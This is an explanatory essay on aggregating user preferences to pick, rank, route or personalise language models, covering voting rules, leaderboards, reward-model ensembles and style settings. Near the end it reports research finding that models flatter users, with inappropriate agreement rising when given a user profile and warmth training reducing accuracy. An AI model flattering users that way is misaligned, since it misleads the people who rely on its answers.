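The more a rule responds to what people report, the more they can gain by misreporting. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if a rule picks one winner from three or more options, and any of them can win, then the rule either makes one voter a dictator or sometimes gives somebody a reason to lie.

In the first example, A wins under the Borda rule if 11 of the 60 casual users falsely rank C above B. When the company maximises average benefit, the lawyers can report a benefit of 0 from A instead of 3, which cuts A's average from 7.0 to 6.1 and makes B win. Under the worst-off rule, the casual users can make B win by reporting a benefit of 2 from C instead of 5. Nash welfare is the easiest to abuse, because a single user can veto a model by reporting 0 for it, which reduces its product to zero.

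Majority contests and the maximal lottery are safe from false rankings in this example, since everyone who dislikes A already votes against it in both of its contests, but they are not always safe. Among the 23 voters in the cycle, someone who ranks the models A, B, C could pretend to prefer B to A. The lottery would then always pick B, instead of sometimes picking C. If C is worth nothing to this voter, the lie helps them whenever B is worth more than three-quarters as much as A.

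Gibbard proved in 1977 that among methods that use chance, only one both rules out such lies and respects unanimity when there are three or more options. It picks a voter at random and follows that person's first choice. In the first example, each casual user would get 8.6 on average, each lawyer 4.5 and each screen-reader user 2.2. Both minorities do better than under A, which gives them 3 and 1, and the overall average falls only from 7.0 to 6.7. The drawback is that at a company with a billion users, a single eccentric voter might choose a default model that nearly everyone else dislikes.

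As before, the danger comes mainly from organised groups, such as a company's staff or the fans of a model that is about to be retired. It also grows if a company announces that strong feelings will count for more, because people then have a reason to exaggerate. Response times and repeated comparisons are harder to fake than a score out of ten, which is another reason to use them.

The table compares the six rules.

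| Rule | What the company must know | Always picks a Condorcet winner | Unaffected by exact copies | How a group can game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority contests | Votes | Yes | No | Create a false cycle |
| Borda rule | Votes | No | No | Rank the main rival last |
| Average benefit | Benefits in a common unit | No | Yes | Exaggerate |
| Worst-off group | Comparable benefits and a list of groups | No | Yes | Understate the benefit of rival models |
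| Nash welfare | Benefits with a meaningful zero | No | Yes | Report a zero |
| Maximal lottery | Votes | Yes | Yes | Create or break a cycle |

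## Should there be one winning model at all?

A company doesn't have to give everyone the same model. When people differ in taste and the choice affects only them, a few models or settings can serve them better than any single model. But the usual votes don't show which models to offer, and some decisions, such as safety rules, have to be the same for everybody.

### Two populations with the same votes

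Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, imagine two populations that each rank six models, a to f.

| Population | Share of users | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | abcdef |
| 1 | 40% | fedcba |
| 2 | 10% each | abcfde, cbdfea, cdafbe, aebfdc, bedfac, adefcb, adefbc, bcefad, bcefda, acdfeb |

In both populations, users split 60–40 on every pair of models in favour of the one that comes earlier in the alphabet. Any method that uses only the totals for each pair, such as the Bradley–Terry model, the Borda rule or maximal lotteries, therefore gives the same result for both. A Bradley–Terry leaderboard would rank the models a, b, c, d, e, f.

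If each user tries the top three models and keeps the one they like best, everyone in population 2 finds their favourite, but 40% of users in population 1 find only the three models they like least. Moving f up to second place would put the favourite of every user in population 1 in the top two, but would help nobody in population 2, where every user ranks f fourth.

In population 1, 40% of users prefer f to both a and b. In population 2, 40% prefer f to a and a different 40% prefer f to b, so nobody prefers f to both. Two votes from the same person would reveal the difference between these populations.

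### Local stability

Haghtalab and colleagues judge a leaderboard by *local stability*, a condition from research on electing committees. A list of k models is locally stable if, for every model left off it, at most 1/k of users prefer that model to everything on the list. The idea is that a group with more than 1/k of the users deserves a place on the list. The Bradley–Terry ranking fails this test in population 1 once the list has three models.

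| Top of the list | Limit (1/k) | Users who prefer f to all of it | Locally stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 100% | 40% | Yes |
| a, b | 50% | 40% | Yes |
| a, b, c | 33% | 40% | No |
| a, b, c, d | 25% | 40% | No |
| a, b, c, d, e | 20% | 40% | No |

The ranking a, f, b, c, d, e passes at every length.

Local stability can't help choose a default model, because with one place the limit is 100% and any model passes. It also protects small groups only when the list is long. The ten screen-reader users in the earlier example of 100 users would not be entitled to a place until the list had more than ten models. It also doesn't account for strength of preference, so a group that slightly prefers an omitted model counts as much as one that can't use anything on the list.

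### Building a fairer list

Some populations have no exactly stable list of a given length, so Haghtalab and colleagues adapt a method that always comes within a fixed factor. To fill k places, it works as follows:

1. Find a random mixture of sets of models, each half the length of the final list. The mixture must be balanced, so that no single model would attract more than its share of users away from a randomly drawn set.
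2. Choose one set from the mixture. A user counts as well served if they like it at least as much as about a quarter of the sets in the mixture. Some set always leaves no more than about a quarter of users badly served, so pick that one.
3. Put its models on the list and set the well-served users aside.
4. Repeat for the remaining users, with half as many places each time, until the list is full.

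Each round cuts the number of badly served users to a quarter but the number of places only to half, so the remaining users get more places per person. For any omitted model, the users served in the first round who would still prefer it make up at most 8/k of the population. The second round adds at most 4/k, the third 2/k, and so on, for a total of at most 16/k. Sampling errors raise this bound slightly.

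This guarantee is 16 times weaker than local stability, and it rules nothing out for a list of 16 models or fewer, since 16/k is then at least 100%. The method produces a full ranking by joining lists of one, two, four, eight and more models, which raises the factor to 64. The case for using it on a top ten therefore depends on simulations, where it did much better than the proof guarantees.

The method also needs far more comparisons from each user than a leaderboard now collects, and the number per person grows roughly in proportion to k. One simulated run for a list of five involved 18,540 users, half of whom made 38 or more comparisons, whereas Chatbot Arena's users averaged fewer than three votes each in the data mentioned earlier. The method also chooses each comparison based on previous answers, so researchers can't simply run it on old votes.

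Haghtalab and colleagues therefore tested it on simulated users. They took 20 leading models and the 20 largest categories of prompt in LMArena's data, and ranked the models separately for each category. Each simulated user's ranking was a random variation on one of these category rankings. When this variation was small, the Bradley–Terry ranking's top four and top five failed local stability. With moderate variation only the top five failed, and with large variation none did. The new rankings passed at every length.

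The simulated users represent tasks more than people. Someone who asks for both code and poems belongs to two categories, so the result is evidence that different tasks favour different models, but not that the public contains large groups with opposed tastes.

The failures also look mild. An early preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro came sixth in the Bradley–Terry ranking, though it was first in two categories that supplied 30% of the users. That exceeds the limits of 25% for the top four and 20% for the top five, which probably explains why both failed. But those users would have lost very little, because the second choices in their categories were the finished Gemini 2.5 Pro and a version of GPT-4o, which held the top two places.

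### How much a second model adds

In the earlier example, the company had to choose one of three models for 60 casual users, 30 lawyers and 10 screen-reader users. If it could offer more than one and each user got the one that suited them best, the results would be as follows.

| Models on offer | Average benefit | Benefit of the worst-off group |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7.0 | 1 |
| A and C | 8.5 | 6 |
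| A, B and C | 8.8 | 7 |

The second model brings most of the gain, while the third adds only 0.3 and might not be worth maintaining. The six voting rules did not all pick the same single model, but when all three are offered, each group gets its favourite. Moondra and colleagues sought this kind of gain when they chose sets of six models from Arena's votes.

The difficulty is matching each person to the right model. A company can choose based on the prompt, what groups of raters prefer, what users say they want, or each person's history.

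### A ranking for each prompt

Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, trained a language model on up to 1.5 million Arena votes to predict a Bradley–Terry score for each of 130 models on a given prompt. The team, which included Arena's founders, wanted to rank models on tasks with too few votes of their own. Questions about SQL, a database language, make up 0.6% of Arena's prompts. A stable ranking takes at least 3,000 votes, so Arena would have to collect half a million votes to rank models on SQL from SQL votes alone. The trained model can manage with fewer because it also learns from votes on similar prompts. For mathematics and for Chinese, it needed only 100 to 250 sample prompts to come close to the ranking produced by thousands of votes.

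It also predicted individual votes much better than the overall ranking did. Its advantage over that ranking was several times the ranking's advantage over a coin toss. Which model people prefer therefore depends heavily on what they ask.

Frick and colleagues used the predictions to build a *router*, a program that sends each prompt to the model most likely to win on it. In January 2025 they entered four routers on Arena, each choosing among 34 models. The best router scored 1389 and the strongest individual model scored 1364, so the router would win about 54% of votes between the two. The gap between their scores in their weakest categories was 51 points, so routing helped most where an individual model did badly. The 25-point lead may be partly luck, because the winning router beat two larger versions for no clear reason, but all four routers outscored every individual model. The largest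 router also came out ahead on LiveBench, a test that a computer can grade, so at least some of the gain came from more correct answers. With a cap on average cost, the same method can reserve expensive models for the prompts that benefit most.

This router accounts for differences between tasks, but not between people who ask the same thing. Two users who write "I'm struggling with a loss" get the same model, though one may want a religious reply and the other a secular one. Frick and colleagues propose personal leaderboards that average the predictions over a user's past prompts, but these reflect what the person asks about, not which answers they like. The router also learns from Arena's votes, so if voters favor replies that agree with the user about a quarrel, it may send those questions to the model that agrees most readily.

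### Several reward models

Developers can instead train several reward models that rank answers differently. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) uses a small group, or *ensemble*, of reward models, each with a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The ensemble is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the reward models that score one answer higher equals the share of raters who prefer it. If 60% of raters always prefer blunt answers and the rest always prefer gentle ones, two reward models can match them perfectly, one that scores blunt answers higher, with a weight of 0.6, and one that scores gentle answers higher, with a weight of 0.4. Developers then train a separate language model on each reward model.

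A small ensemble can represent a large population for the same reason that a small poll can. On any pair of answers, the squared error of a random sample of n raters averages at most 1/(4n). With 25 raters, that bound is 0.01, which means a typical error of at most about ten percentage points, whether the population is a thousand or a billion.

Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, even for a single prompt, so the researchers add reward models one at a time and train each on the disagreement that the earlier ones don't capture. They tested this on four datasets, one of which used simulated raters. Ensembles of two to four reward models matched the raters' splits on new prompts better than any single reward model that always sides with the majority. The gains levelled off at about six models.

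That is a weak test, because the comparison counted only which answer scored higher, while a standard reward model can also predict a 60–40 split from the gap between two scores. The experiment also did not test whether users were happier with the resulting language models. The datasets with human raters had only about four to eight votes per pair, so some of the splits must come from careless raters. An ensemble that reproduces those splits counts careless votes as real differences in preference.

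A calibrated ensemble can also represent groups that do not exist. If trained on votes from Haghtalab and colleagues' population 2, it could contain two reward models, one with a weight of 0.6 that ranks the options from a to f and one with a weight of 0.4 that ranks them from f to a. The ensemble would match the votes on every pair exactly, and the company would build a version for people whose favourite is f, although nobody in that population ranks f above fourth. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise votes cannot identify the real groups or show what people would pick from a larger set.

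Once a company has several versions, it can show users an answer from each, combine the answers into one, match a version to what the user says they want, or pick a version at random according to the weights. Random choice suits creative work, where variety is useful. For most other requests, it would satisfy fewer people than always following the majority, as in the earlier 60–40 example. Matching avoids that loss but requires knowing what the user wants.

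### Letting users choose

The simplest way to find out which style a user prefers is to ask. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* reports that OpenAI added Professional, Candid and Quirky styles with GPT-5.1, and about a month later, in December 2025, introduced controls for warmth, enthusiasm, headings and lists, and emoji. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new personality settings let you pick the vibe* lists seven styles in all, including Friendly, Efficient and Cynical. Each of the four controls can be set to more, default or less, so users could choose from 567 combinations. According to OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, the controls change how the model replies but not what it can do, and turning down the warmth should not make an answer shorter or less complete.

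Settings work well for traits that people can name. Three switches would give each of the five users in the earlier example the length, tone and caveats they wanted. A switch is also clearer evidence of what someone wants than a vote. Setting replies to "brief" states a preference about length, but someone who picks the shorter of two answers may have liked its tone or spotted a mistake in the other.

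Some preferences are harder to satisfy with a settings menu. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, it pointed to new style and warmth controls as part of the replacement, but the protests suggest that some users did not consider a warmer GPT-5.2 an equivalent. The company also still has to choose a default for people who never open the settings.

Styles that share an underlying model can also affect each other. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces part of the habit to training for the Nerdy style, which had accidentally rewarded metaphors about creatures. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that Nerdy produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, and that training then spread the habit to other styles. As a result, people who had never chosen Nerdy saw the goblins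 too. OpenAI switched Nerdy off in March 2026, which took the style away from people who liked it.

Unlike goblins, flattery would be harmful and hard to notice, and a warm style might well encourage it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite research in which training models to be warm made them less accurate and more sycophantic in some cases. A company that offers a warmth control should therefore test each setting for accuracy rather than assume that only the tone has changed.

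### A model for each person

Gârbacea argues that models should learn each individual's preferences. A single model has to use one level of formality and detail for everyone, but an adaptive one can give a minority what it wants without taking anything from the majority. It can also adjust as one person's needs change, since someone may want a quick fix when a website is down and a full explanation when there is more time.

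Gârbacea's paper answers several objections. One is that most users are already satisfied. She replies that they have never tried a personalised model, and that average satisfaction hides the people whom the default suits badly. Another is that a separate model for each of a billion people would cost too much. But a company can keep one shared model and add a small set of parameters, called an *adapter*, for each user. One existing system serves thousands of adapters from a single graphics chip. The company can also describe the user in the prompt, which requires no training. A third objection is that tastes are unstable. She replies that some, such as preferred style and level of expertise, are fairly stable, and that a good system would treat the others as passing needs.

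The evidence that personalisation benefits users is still thin. Gârbacea reports that personalised models beat ordinary ones by 15–30% on LaMP, a benchmark with tasks such as writing a headline in the style of a person's earlier ones. This shows that a model can use someone's history to imitate them, but not that it serves them better. As noted earlier, personal tuning brought only a marginal gain with the real raters in *PRISM-X*.

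Too little data per person may be part of the reason. In their later survey, Halpern and colleagues explain that most methods assume people differ along a few shared dimensions, then estimate each user's position on them from a handful of choices. These estimates should work for someone with a common combination of tastes, but they are least reliable for people whose tastes don't fit the shared dimensions. Those may be the same people a majority vote serves badly.

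A wrong guess about a user's preferences can also leave them worse off than the default would have. If a model concludes from two hurried questions that a user likes short answers, it may leave out something important when they ask about a diagnosis. Gârbacea suggests that a model should ask when it is unsure, and that users should be able to see, correct and delete what it has learned about them.

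### What adapting to users costs

Every additional version of a model needs its own training, testing and safeguards. A company can run a full set of safety tests on five versions, but not on a billion personalised ones, so it would have to test the personalisation method on a sample of users and trust that everyone else's versions behave similarly. This is one reason Halpern and colleagues favour small ensembles.

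Personalisation also requires intimate data. Gârbacea warns that a system can infer people's politics, health, finances or sexual orientation from seemingly innocent preferences about style and subject. A company, or anyone else who obtained the profile, could use this knowledge to find the argument or emotional appeal most likely to persuade a particular person.

A model that adapts to someone's views may reinforce them. Gârbacea calls one version of this *value lock-in*. People often revise their opinions when something challenges them, and a model that always suits their current values removes that challenge. Personal models may also push people further apart. But a single default model influences opinions too, and may push people towards the same cautious middle. Gârbacea cites research in which extensive use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on contested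 questions.

The best-measured drawback is flattery tailored to the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a one-paragraph user profile raised inappropriate agreement by between 0.3 percentage points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 (GPT-4o Mini). A profile of someone else made little difference, so the increase came from information about the particular user, not just from a longer prompt.

Past conversations had a smaller effect. A long conversation full of personal detail raised the rate by about two points, even when it came from a different person, while a long conversation about science and coding lowered it by 1.5. When such a technical conversation came between the profile and the question, the profile's average effect fell from 7.0 points to 3.9. These figures come from invented users and questions designed to invite agreement, so they don't measure how often memory features mislead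 real people. They do suggest withholding the profile when a question calls for correction, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend considering. For example, a program that checks a tax return doesn't need to know that the user is proud of preparing it themselves, though a program that recommends restaurants does need to know that the user is vegetarian.

### Decisions that everyone shares

Giving users separate models cannot settle a disagreement about what a model may do to other people. If one user wants a chatbot that will write threatening letters and another wants one that won't, giving each their favourite ignores the people who receive the letters. Gârbacea accepts this and divides a model's behaviour into three categories.

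| Treatment | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Adapt freely | Style, tone, length, format, language and level of expertise |
| Adapt with safeguards | Questions about values, sensitive or emotional subjects, vulnerable users |
| Same for everyone | Factual accuracy, safety-critical information, content that harms others |

Her test is whether a behaviour mainly affects the user or also affects others. It works well for emoji and for instructions on making a weapon, but many conversations fall in between. Personalisation would give each of the two flatmates who quarrelled over the washing-up the flattering chatbot they prefer, leaving both worse off. They need a shared rule, such as requiring the chatbot to consider the other person's point of view, even though each flatmate might experience the difference as a matter of tone.

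Someone has to choose these common rules, and people disagree about them, so all the problems of aggregation return. A company still has to decide where to draw the lines between the three categories, how much risk to accept, which versions are worth maintaining, and what default to give new users, about whom it knows nothing. Gârbacea proposes settling the boundaries through open deliberation that people can contest, much as legal systems make rules for citizens with different values.

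Personalisation leaves users with fewer things to decide collectively. A vote on a single model combines its safety rules with the length and warmth of its answers and its use of bullet points, so a person may vote for an unsafe model because they like how it writes. If users can set the style themselves, a company can ask about the rules separately and get a clearer answer.

Several proposals would limit how far a model adapts to its user, even within those rules. Gârbacea would let a model satisfy a user's preferences only to the extent that it also exposes the user to a range of views, and she points out that many people say they don't want to live in a filter bubble. Halpern and colleagues would restrict users to a few shared versions of the model. They note that a neutral answer is often safer on highly contested subjects, although neutral wording can hide bias.

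They also show how to remove extreme reward models from an ensemble without losing much calibration. They measure how extreme a reward model is by comparing how often it disagrees with a randomly chosen rater to the lowest rate any reward model could achieve. Suppose 5% of raters always disagree with the other 95%. A reward model that matches the 5% disagrees with a random rater 95% of the time, while the best possible one disagrees 5% of the time, so the procedure could discard the first. The figures would be the same whether the 5% wanted more emoji or more encouragement to violence. A company that wants to exclude dangerous views but keep harmless minority tastes therefore has to look at what the disagreement is about and whom it could hurt.
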